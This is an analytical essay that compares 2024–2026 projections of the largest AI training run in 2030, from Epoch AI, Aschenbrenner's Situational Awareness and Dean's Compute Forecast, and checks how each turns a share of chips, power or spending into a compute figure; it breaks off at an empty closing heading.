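# The Share of AI Spending Assigned to a Single Training Run in Projections for 2030

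## How a share of spending becomes a figure for training compute

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The number of arithmetic operations they perform is the run's training compute. For the largest models, training compute was growing about fourfold a year as of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so forecasters of AI in 2030 often start with that year's largest training run.

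A forecast of training compute requires an estimate of how much computing power the world will have and a guess at how much of it one company will put into one run. Chip orders, factory plans and electricity contracts help forecasters estimate the world total. The fraction is harder to estimate because companies rarely disclose how they divide up their chips.

The guess about a single run's share strongly affects the training compute figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that the AI chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 were equal to 16 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A training run that used 2 percent of them for 100 days at ordinary efficiency would perform about 1.1e27 operations (1.1 times ten to the 27th power), some 55 times the total for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A run that used 20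 percent of the same chips for 100 days would perform 1.1e28. That tenfold difference equals about twenty months of growth at fourfold a year.

Four projections from 2024 and 2025 handle this guess differently. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of superintelligence. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* extrapolates the largest training clusters to 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examines how power, chips, data and communication delays might limit scaling. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, estimates the chips behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Its figures stop at the end of 2027, but the method also applies to later years. Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind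 commissioned, in September 2025.

### Operations, chips and money

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and about 2e15 with less precise 8-bit numbers.

The H100-equivalent puts different chips on one scale. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compared chips at 16-bit precision in 2024, but *AI Chip Sales*, its running database, compares them at 8 bits. Dean compares chips by operations multiplied by bit width. The choice usually makes no difference, because halving the bit width roughly doubles the speed of both the H100 and the chip being compared with it. It does matter when a manufacturer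 quotes a speed without stating the precision. Amazon's planned clusters of 100,000 Trainium2 chips had a quoted peak of 65e18 FLOP per second, which Epoch AI counted as 66,000 H100-equivalents if the figure referred to 16-bit arithmetic and 33,000 if it referred to 8-bit.

The installed stock is the total of all AI chips in operation at a given time, measured in H100-equivalents. It is smaller than the number of chips sold because chips spend weeks or months in storage or unfinished data centres before they are used. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation gives the 16 million above, and a two-quarter delay gives about 12 million. A company with 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have 8, 10 or 13 percent of the world's chips, depending on whether the total used is 20, 16 or 12 million.

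No training run reaches the full peak speed of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The fraction of peak speed a run achieves is called utilisation. Dean assumes 30 to 40 percent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for runs on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model spends much of its time generating its own attempts at problems.

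Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money that companies spend in a year on chips, buildings and power equipment. Chips alone cost tens of billions of dollars a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026). Aschenbrenner estimates that Nvidia's chips make up only about half the cost of a cluster. Worldwide AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year by mid-2026.

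### The identity

Six quantities multiply together to give the size of a run:

**training compute = installed stock × company share × run share × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds**

The company share is the fraction of the installed stock that one developer can use, whether or not it owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, while Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use the large portion of Google's chips that Google rents out or uses for other purposes. The run share is the fraction of the developer's available chips that work on its largest training run. The rest answer customers' queries, run experiments, generate training data or train smaller models. Multiplying the company share by the run share gives the combined share, the fraction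 of the world's installed stock that works on one run during that run.

The 2 percent run above could come from a developer that can use 10 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million, and puts 20 percent of those, or 320,000, on the run. At 1e15 FLOP per second each, their combined peak is 3.2e20 FLOP per second. Utilisation of 40 percent reduces that to 1.28e20. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses 1.1e27 FLOP. A developer with 40 percent of the stock and a run share of 5 percent would reach the same number, because only the combined share affects the size of the run here. This makes forecasts easier to compare, but two forecasters can agree on that size while making different assumptions about how much of the stock one developer can use.

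The identity works for a real model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At peak speed those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the actual total at 4e25, so utilisation was about 40 percent.

Epoch AI's headline figure for 2030 is 2e29 FLOP, the compute that 16 million H100-equivalents would perform in six months at 2e15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation. This calculation starts from the chips used in the run, so it requires no assumption about their share of the world's stock. The share determines how many chips the world must have for one developer to devote 16 million to a run, which is 80 million if the run gets 20 percent of the stock and 800 million if it gets 2 percent. Using the chips' 16-bit speed instead of their 8-bit speed would halve the compute, so forecasts are comparable only if they use the same precision.

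A longer run can make up for a smaller share of the chip stock. Epoch AI considered runs of two to nine months, reasoning that developers will not want to wait much longer while better chips and algorithms keep arriving. Two percent of the stock for nine months provides as much compute as 9 percent for two months. If a quoted share comes with no duration, the training compute it implies could vary by a factor of about four.

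### Chips in operation and chips bought in a year

Some forecasts give the installed stock of chips, and others give the number of new chips added in one year. In a fast-growing industry the two figures are similar in size, so they are easy to confuse. Dean projects 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026 and production of 60 million more during 2027, for a total of 100 million at the end of that year. A cluster of 6 million would be 15 percent of the opening stock, 10 percent of the year's production and 6 percent of the closing stock.

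The gap between the last two figures depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock multiplies by *g* over a year and few chips retire, the year's purchases make up (*g* − 1)/*g* of the closing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so that year's chips were two-thirds of the total. Growth has since been a little slower. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), gives a factor of 2.6 for total capacity. Both rates imply a ratio of about 60 percent, the same as Dean's for 2027. If growth fell to a factor of 1.5 a year, the ratio would drop to a third, and a given fraction of one year's chips would be a much smaller fraction of the stock.

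Spending figures usually measure the flow, because investment is reported by year. *Situational Awareness* gives the cost of the largest training cluster in one table and yearly worldwide AI investment in another. Dividing the first by the second gives a capital share. The identity instead uses a combined share, which equals the capital share multiplied by the year's purchases and divided by the installed stock. If the capital share is 30 percent and the stock triples during the year, the combined share is 20 percent of the closing stock.

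The conversion is rough because it assumes that the cluster costs as much per unit of computing power as everyone else's chips, and that the whole cluster is used for the training run. It also assumes that the cluster is bought in a single year, though a company may build it over two or three years with money from each year's investment.

### Building a cluster and renting one

The cost of a training run can mean the price of buying the hardware or the price of using it during the run. For GPT-4, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the run. The smaller figure is an amortised cost, which counts only the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips arrive. A three-month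 run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's value at the start of the run, which is already below the purchase price for chips that have been on the market for a while. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are on average about twice the amortised cost, partly because most large developers own their chips or rent them on private terms.

Aschenbrenner calls it a mistake to quote the common figure of $100 million for GPT-4. He prefers about $500 million, the cost of keeping some 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for two to three years at a dollar an hour each. He argues that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and that the developer also needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models. This is a good reason to use the cost of building the cluster when asking whether anyone can raise the money. Cottier and colleagues make much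 the same point about capital barriers, and use the amortised cost to study the economics of training and running models over time.

The numerator and denominator of a share must measure the same kind of cost. If yearly investment were $20 billion, GPT-4's hardware would be 4 percent of it and its amortised cost 0.2 percent, but only the 4 percent compares two costs of the same kind. *AI in 2030* projects that the gap will persist at larger scales, with hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest models of 2030 and an amortised development cost of billions for each model.

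Denain and Wu do the reverse calculation, from FLOP to rental dollars. They divide the training compute by peak speed, utilisation and the 3,600 seconds in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. The 1.1e27 FLOP run takes about 770 million chip-hours, which cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion at their price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Buying its 320,000 H100s at about $30,000 each would cost $9.6 billion, and perhaps twice that with buildings, power and networking.

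Reported figures for company spending mostly cover renting compute, not buying it. News outlets reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) in 2024. Epoch AI notes that these were that year's cloud bills, not the price of the data centres.

### The share while a run lasts and the share of a year

A developer that puts 40 percent of its fleet on one run for three months has spent 10 percent of its year's compute on it. Either percentage gives the run's training compute if it is paired with the matching duration, which is three months for the 40 percent and twelve months for the 10 percent. Pairing the yearly 10 percent with a three-month duration gives only a quarter of the true training compute.

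Because fleets grow during the year, dividing a three-month run's share of the fleet by four gives only a rough estimate of its share of the year's compute. If a fleet triples over twelve months at a constant percentage rate, a run that takes 40 percent of it throughout the first quarter uses about 6 percent of the year's compute, while the same share throughout the last quarter uses about 14 percent. A run that begins with 40 percent of such a fleet and adds no chips has only 30 percent after three months. A projection that gives a run's share of the fleet should therefore also give the date to which that share applies.

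*AI in 2030* gives its share for runs "when operating". Denain and Wu instead divide the cost of a company's final training runs, the ones that produce released models, by a year's spending on research and development compute, which excludes inference. If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and serving users, a run that uses 10 percent of the year's total compute uses 20 percent of the year's research compute.

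A share of spending for "training" may also cover much more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the compute behind a model, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, comes to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. A share of spending is also not quite the same as a share of FLOP. Research jobs leave chips idle more often, between experiments or after a crash, and Denain and Wu warn that a dollar of research compute may buy fewer operations than a dollar of final training, so a final run with 10 percent of the research budget probably performs more than 10 percent of the FLOP.

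## Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and its 26% share

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Shortages of electric power, chips or training data might limit growth, as might what the researchers call the latency wall, a lower limit on training time that arises because a model's layers have to calculate in sequence and chips must wait for each other's results. For each constraint, they estimated the largest run possible in 2030. They left open whether anyone will pay for such a run, though they briefly discussed why the economic returns to AI might justify it.

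The share in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis is a share of chips and power, not budgets. Its central value, 26 percent, is the fraction of the world's AI chips that the best-supplied company could use for one run. It is the product of the company's share of the world's chips, 33 percent, and the share of its own chips that it would use for the run, 80 percent. The researchers applied the same 26 percent to the electric power available to AI data centres in the United States.

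### The run that the trend calls for

Epoch AI reached its headline figure of 2e29 FLOP by extending a trend in training compute, without using the share assigned to a single run. It started from the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B and multiplied by 4.1 for each of the six years to 2030, which gives 1.8e29. Starting from 5e25, the size of the largest runs up to then, and growing fourfold a year gives almost the same result. Epoch AI then used constraints to test whether the world could support a run of that size.

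The trend has continued since. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times as large. Reaching that size would take 3.7 years after Grok 4 at fivefold annual growth, or 4.3 years at fourfold, so it would happen in 2029 at either rate.

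The trend run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months. Epoch AI estimated its power demand by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts each with cooling, networking and other overheads. A run 5,000 times as large would need 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, training to move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers (another factor of two), and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's demand, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

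Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months, which leaves little room for longer runs. Epoch AI later estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, a bigger run needs more or faster chips.

### Google's third of the chips

The 33 percent figure is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI derived it in an appendix by estimating the chip stocks of four well-supplied companies, in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, and dividing the largest stock by an estimate of the world total.

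Epoch AI estimated Meta's stock as a range. The lower end, 150,000 H100s, is the analyst firm Omdia's estimate of what Meta had acquired by the end of 2023. The upper end, the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, is what Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. Because the upper end is a target for a year later, Meta's actual stock was probably well below it.

Microsoft's total was harder to estimate. Omdia credited it with 150,000 H100s too, but Microsoft reportedly planned to triple its AI chips to 1.8 million by December 2024, which implies that it already had 600,000 of various ages. The researchers assumed that it had bought 150,000 chips from each of Nvidia's last four generations, with each generation about 0.48 times as fast as the next. That comes to 150,000 × (1 + 0.48 + 0.23 + 0.11), or 273,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft might also have bought as many as 140,000 H100s in the first quarter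 of 2024, based on its estimated 19 percent share of Nvidia's revenue.

Google publishes little about its TPUs, the AI chips it designs. TechInsights, another analyst firm, estimated shipments of 1.5 million in 2022 and 2 million in 2023. Most were probably fifth-generation chips, which came in an efficient version and a faster one. Outsiders did not know the mix, so Epoch's researchers assumed the faster version made up anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. They added between 250,000 and 1.5 million fourth-generation chips. They ignored Google's Nvidia chips because Google trains its flagship models on TPUs.

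Amazon had 50,000 H100s and was only starting to bring its own Trainium2 chips online, so the researchers judged that it was unlikely to have more than Google.

| Stock at the start of 2024 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Meta | 150,000 to 600,000 |
| Microsoft | 150,000 to 600,000 |
| Google (TPUs only) | 400,000 to 1.4 million |
| All H100s, all owners | 500,000 to 1.6 million |
| All other GPUs, all owners | 200,000 to 1 million |
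| World total | 1.5 to 3.5 million |

The upper limit for H100s is 1.6 million, which is Nvidia's data-centre revenue, at an annual rate of $47.5 billion, divided by $30,000 a chip. The world total includes H100s, other GPUs and Google's TPUs, but not Amazon's own chips. Its range is narrower than the 1.1 to 4 million found by adding the separate low and high ends. This is expected because Epoch AI gives 80 percent confidence intervals, and the separate errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction.

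The researchers used these stocks to estimate Google's share at 33 percent, with a range of 20 to 50 percent. Dividing the geometric midpoint of Google's range, about 750,000 chips, by that of the world total, about 2.3 million, also gives 33 percent. The same calculation gives Meta and Microsoft about 13 percent each. The 33 percent therefore depends on Google's chip count, which was the hardest to estimate. If Google had 400,000 H100-equivalents and everyone else was at the high end of their ranges, its share was 13 percent. If it had 1.4 million and everyone else was at the low end, its share was 67 percent.

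A more serious weakness is that the estimate counts every chip Google owned, including those its AI developers could not use. Epoch AI has since concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The researchers also used the early 2024 share for 2030 without forecasting how it might change.

### The 80 percent for training

Companies use some of their chips to answer users' queries, so Epoch AI multiplied the 33 percent by 80 percent to get the share left for training. The result is 26 percent, with a range of 16 to 40 percent.

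The 80 percent figure starts from a theoretical argument in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Developers can often get the same quality of answers by using more compute in training or by using more each time the model runs. For example, a small model trained on extra data can match a larger one and needs less compute to run. As a rule of thumb, ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore switch to 10 and 10, reducing its total from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. The total is smallest when the two amounts are equal.

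The rule of thumb does not have to be exact. Suppose that raising training compute by a factor of 10^β cuts inference compute by a factor of 10^α. If a developer spends *T* on training and *I* on inference, and moves a distance *t* along this trade-off, its total is

**10^(βt) × *T* + 10^(−αt) × *I***

If the developer has already found the cheapest mix, the slope of this expression at *t* = 0 is zero, so β*T* = α*I* and training gets α/(α + β) of the total. If ten times more training saved a factor of 100 in inference, training would get two-thirds. One side would get ten times as much as the other only if α and β differed tenfold, and the evidence on known techniques does not support a trade that lopsided.

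This is a good argument that neither training nor inference spending should dwarf the other, and Epoch AI claims only that the two should be comparable. The argument fails if developers have already used up the available trade-offs, and it assumes that they know in advance how heavily people will use a model. OpenAI's figures provide some support. Sam Altman said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took around 10 trillion tokens, at roughly three times the cost per token, so the two costs were similar.

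Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and the lead author of the 2024 analysis, was more cautious in an interview with Filan (2024) on episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, recorded while the work was under way. He thought OpenAI might well be splitting its compute evenly, but that Meta was not, since it used only a small fraction of its chips for training. He wanted more evidence before relying on the argument.

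The researchers assumed that training and inference would use equal compute in 2029, that training compute would then grow fourfold, and that the inference load in 2030 would come from 2029's models. Under these assumptions, training's share rises from 50 percent in 2029 to 80 percent in 2030. Epoch AI's explanation contains a slip, however, because the researchers assign one-quarter of 2030's compute to inference and three-quarters to training, then conclude that training gets 80 percent.

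If training compute is one unit in 2029 and grows to four, and inference takes one more, training gets four-fifths of the total. If instead the total is four units and inference takes one of them, training gets three-quarters. The 80 percent figure fits the stated assumption that training compute itself grows fourfold. Using 75 percent would only lower the combined share from 26 percent to 25, and the resulting difference in training compute equals less than three weeks of growth at the trend rate.

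The starting assumption is harder to defend. If training and inference could use equal compute in 2029, it is not clear why they should split it 80 to 20 a year later. The argument makes more sense if the equality applies to each generation of models. Each generation would then use as much compute for inference as for training, but a year later, when training the next generation takes four times as much. The split would be 80 to 20 every year, including 2029, provided that new models need hardly any inference in the year of their release. If training and inference were instead equal within each year, training would get 50 percent and the combined share would be about 17 percent.

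The 80 percent figure also depends on fast growth. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, training's share of the total is *g*/(*g* + 1) by the same reasoning, which is only 67 percent if training compute doubles each year.

In the main text, Epoch AI gives a simpler justification. A company can use a new cluster first for a big training run and later for serving customers, so training might take "as much as 80%" of its capacity at the start of the run. This is plausible for a company that has just finished a very large cluster, but Epoch AI then uses that upper limit as its central value.

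### All training as one run

The 80 percent covers training of every kind, but Epoch AI assigned all of it to the largest run, leaving nothing for experiments, abandoned runs, smaller models or the generation of training data. This assumption matters far more than the choice between 75 and 80 percent.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Final training runs have since turned out to account for a minority of research and development compute spending at the companies with usable figures.

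In its analysis of data, Epoch AI considered what would happen if developers ran short of human-made text and had an existing model write training data for a model with ten times its training compute. Generating the data would take about as much compute as the training run itself. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its projections because it was uncertain how useful the data would be. A developer that relied on it would have to divide the 80 percent between the two jobs, leaving about 40 percent of its chips for the run.

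Epoch AI calculated that a lab with a quarter of the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 could perform 6e27 FLOP in six months, using 8-bit arithmetic. The largest training runs up to then had used about 5e25 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Grok 4, a year later, used about a twelfth of 6e27. Some of the gap arose because the chips arrived over the course of 2024 and clusters take months to build, and some because actual runs were shorter. But a lab that put most of its new chips into one run would still have come much closer to 6e27 than anyone did.

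### 30 GW of power, 8 GW for one run

The share enters the power estimate as the last step. Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centres at about 40 GW in 2024 and expected it to grow 15 percent a year, to 90 GW by 2030. Data centres with no AI work accounted for 37 GW, and at 8 percent growth they would need about 60 GW. The remaining 30 GW would be available for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. Then

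**30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW**

The trend run needs 6 GW, so a company with this share could power it with some capacity left over. Over seven months, 8 GW would support a run of nearly 3e29 FLOP.

The margin is thin because the 30 GW for AI is total data-centre capacity minus the much larger amount that other uses need. Forecasts of non-AI growth ranged from 8 to 11 percent a year. At 11 percent, other data centres would need 69 GW in 2030, leaving only 21 GW for AI. A 26 percent share of that is 5.5 GW, slightly too little for the trend run. Raising the non-AI growth forecast by three percentage points therefore reduces the power available to the run as much as cutting its share by almost a third.

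The calculation also applies Google's share of the world's chips in 2024 to US power capacity in 2030. Epoch AI used chips because the data on them were better and because a company with more chips generally has more power. That is reasonable as a rough guide, but Google's share of US capacity in 2030 could be quite different.

A run of this kind would have to draw on data centres in several regions at once. Epoch AI expected that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, based on company plans and what utilities thought they could deliver, and this estimate does not use a share. The researchers' model sets the power limit at the larger of the single-campus figure and one company's part of the national supply, so a low share cannot push the limit below what a campus could support. A 5 GW campus could reach the trend figure by itself if the run lasted more than 300 days, longer than the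 nine months the researchers otherwise allow.

With the uncertainties included, the power available to one run could be 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. The trend figure is in the middle of that range. Epoch AI concluded that power was most likely to be the first limit, followed by chips.

### Two different 100 millions

The chip estimate has a higher central value, 9e29 FLOP, and rests on a figure of 100 million H100-equivalents. That figure is easy to misread because Epoch AI uses it for two separate quantities. One is the number of chips the world would need for the trend run to be possible. The researchers estimated that the run would take almost 20 million chips and assumed that one lab could get at most about 20 percent of production, which implies a world total of about 100 million. The other is their median projection of the chips available for one run in 2030, after allowing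 for chips that go to competing labs or serve customers.

The arithmetic supports reading the median projection of 100 million H100-equivalents as the chips available to a single run, not the world's entire stock. At 2e15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation, that many chips take about 130 days to perform 9e29 FLOP. This is 4.3 months, near the middle of the two to nine months that Epoch AI allows for a run. If 100 million were the entire stock and the run got 26 percent of it, the run would take 500 days.

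Dividing 100 million by 26 percent gives a world stock of about 385 million H100-equivalents, and the analysis's growth assumptions lead to a similar total. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024, production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, and each year's chips to be 44 percent faster than the previous year's. With 50 percent growth, the chips made from 2024 to the end of 2030 add up to about 375 million H100-equivalents. With 30 percent growth, they add up to 180 million, so a world total of 100 million would be too low for any growth rate in the range.

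The projected supply of chips is about four times what the trend run requires, but the supply of power is much tighter. At the efficiency the researchers expected for 2030, each H100-equivalent would draw about 425 watts, so 100 million of them would need more than 40 GW. That exceeds the 30 GW projected for all AI data centres in the United States.

The published median was also higher than Sevilla had guessed in the interview with Filan. He thought then that a run using all the GPUs in production might reach 1e30 FLOP by the end of the decade, while the analysis projects almost that much for a single company.

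The range around the median is wide, from 20 million to 400 million chips and from 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about how fast production will grow. Six years of growth would multiply output by about 5 at 30 percent a year and by 64 at 100 percent. The range for the share, 16 to 40 percent, spans a factor of only 2.5. If the uncertainties are independent, the share accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of the number of chips.

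Epoch AI gives the share a range of 10 to 40 percent in its summary and 16 to 40 percent in its appendix. Its discussion of chips applies the 10 to 40 percent range to what a lab owns, before any deduction for inference. All of these ranges describe how much one company could gather, so none has a low end that reflects a company with many other uses for its chips. Epoch AI's model also links several of its inputs, so that fast growth in chip production tends to go with fast growth in power capacity, but it doesn't link the share to other inputs. In practice, a developer might give a larger part of its chips to its main run when they are scarce and run more experiments when they are plentiful.

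### The $200 billion footnote

In a footnote, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster would cost about $200 billion. It assumed a three-month run, which needs 30 million H100-equivalents instead of 16 million. That many actual H100s would cost $900 billion at $30,000 each, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 44 percent faster and 10 percent more expensive each year. After six years, one chip would do the work of 8.9 H100s and cost about $53,000, so the cluster would need 3.4 million chips, costing $180 billion in total. With chips from 2029, a year older, the total would be $235 billion. The $200 billion estimate lies between these two totals.

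The result is sensitive to how quickly chips get cheaper. The footnote's assumptions mean that a dollar buys 31 percent more computing power each year, or five times as much after six years. When calculating the cost of power plants in the same analysis, Epoch AI assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, or grows eightfold in six. At that rate, the cluster would cost about $110 billion. Lengthening the run to six months would also roughly halve the cost, because it would need half as many chips.

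The $200 billion covers the chips but not the buildings, and the developer might also have to pay for power plants. Epoch AI put the cost of powering the chips at around 40 percent of their price by 2030, which would add about $80 billion. The researchers did not estimate worldwide AI investment in 2030, so their figures can't be used to calculate a training run's share of it.

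## Situational Awareness and the trillion-dollar cluster

*Situational Awareness* estimates the cost of the largest training cluster of 2030 and total worldwide AI investment that year. Aschenbrenner never states what fraction of the world's chips or money the largest cluster would get, though he does remark that a single training cluster won't take a whole year's chip production. Dividing the figures in his table for the largest cluster by those in his table for the world gives 12 to 21 percent for 2030, depending on the columns used, and 1 to 3 percent for 2024.

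### The largest cluster and the world total

Aschenbrenner starts from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 on a cluster he estimates at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training compute had been growing about 3.2-fold a year. He extends that trend to the end of the decade, so the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years.

| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
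|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 10 times | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 100 times | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1,000 times | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 10,000 times | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW |

The power column is based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a round number below the 1.4 kilowatts that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100 with its cooling, networking and storage. Aschenbrenner expected later chips to be more efficient but used the same figure in every row.

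His other table covers AI investment by everyone.

| Year | AI investment in the year | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | AI power as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1 to 2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% |

*Situational Awareness* estimates AI investment in 2024 at $100 billion to $200 billion. It starts from Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were heading for $100 billion a year, and adds other companies' chips and the buildings, power and cooling that make up close to half of data-centre spending. It then assumes that investment doubles every year. As a check, it cites a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which it says implies more than $700 billion of total spending.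 It describes both tables as back-of-the-envelope estimates.

### Dividing one table by the other

In dollars, the 2030 cluster costs $1 trillion or more out of $8 trillion, which is a capital share of at least 12.5 percent.

The cluster draws 100 GW. In the 2030 row, AI as a whole uses as much electricity as the United States produces, about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, or 485 GW on average. The cluster's share of AI's power use is therefore about 21 percent.

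The cluster uses 100 million of the "many 100s of millions" of chips shipped, which could be a third of them if 300 million ship or an eighth if 800 million do. The power column allows a more precise estimate. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 485 GW would power 485 million chips, and 100 million is again 21 percent of that. The other rows follow the same relation. In 2024, 5 to 10 million chips would draw 5 to 10 GW, or 1 to 2 percent of US production. Aschenbrenner seems to have calculated the power column from the year's chip shipments. If so, the power share and the chip share are the same estimate in different units, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Both would also be shares of one year's new chips, and the cluster's share of all chips in operation would be smaller.

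Aschenbrenner gives only rough sizes for the earlier years, such as "billions", so the dollar share for those years has to be estimated from figures in his notes. An H100 costs about $25,000, the chips are about half the cost of a cluster, and computing power per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year. Counting that improvement from 2024, the largest cluster would cost about $5 billion in 2024, $27 billion in 2026 and $150 billion in 2028.

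| Year | Cluster's share of AI power | Cluster's share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 to 2% | about 3% |
| 2026 | 4% | about 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | about 8% |
| 2030 | 21% | 12.5% or more |

The power share rises much faster than the dollar share because the two tables use different prices. In the cluster table, the cost per H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2022 to $10,000 in 2030. In the investment table it changes much less, from between $15,000 and $30,000 in 2024 ($150 billion for 5 to 10 million chips) to about $16,500 in 2030 ($8 trillion for 485 million). Aschenbrenner does not explain why the owner of the largest cluster would pay so much less than everyone else.

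There are two simple ways to make the tables agree. At the worldwide price per chip, the cluster costs $1.65 trillion, which still fits "$1T+", and its share of spending is 21 percent. At the cluster's price per chip, $8 trillion buys 800 million chips worldwide, and the cluster's share of them is 12.5 percent. But 800 million chips would need about 800 GW, well over the 100 percent of US electricity in Aschenbrenner's table. I see no way to choose between the two from the essay, so 12.5 to 21 percent is the fairest reading. Epoch AI's 26 percent is higher than both, but it is a share of all chips and of US data-centre power, while Aschenbrenner's figures imply a share of one year's additions.

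### Why the share rises

The share rises because Aschenbrenner assumes that the largest cluster's computing power grows about threefold a year while total investment grows twofold. The cluster's cost grows more slowly than its computing power, by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 a year, because chips get cheaper. As a result, the cluster's share of spending only quadruples between 2024 and 2030 at his minimum price for the cluster, while its share of chips grows at least tenfold.

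Situational Awareness projects that the largest cluster will have a thousand times as many chips in 2030 as in 2024. Growth in worldwide chip shipments accounts for a factor of 50 to 100 of that increase, and the cluster's larger share of those shipments accounts for the remaining factor of 10 to 20.

If the largest training cluster kept growing threefold each year and total AI spending twofold, one cluster would take a full year's chips by about 2034. Before then, either the cluster's growth would have to slow or total spending would have to grow faster.

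Aschenbrenner explains the rising share in a footnote. In 2024, many companies had clusters big enough to train a frontier model, but he expects the AI industry to consolidate into a few leading labs. With fewer rivals, the largest lab would get a bigger fraction of the world's chips.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and found that they were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled. If both companies kept up that pace, their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent by the end of 2030. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, also discussed the prospect of two labs controlling most of the world's compute.

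However, consolidation only raises a company's share of the world's chips. A developer with 40 percent of them would still have to put half of its chips into one cluster to reach 20 percent of the world's total there. Aschenbrenner does not discuss how a lab would divide its chips between its largest cluster and everything else.

### What the cluster is for

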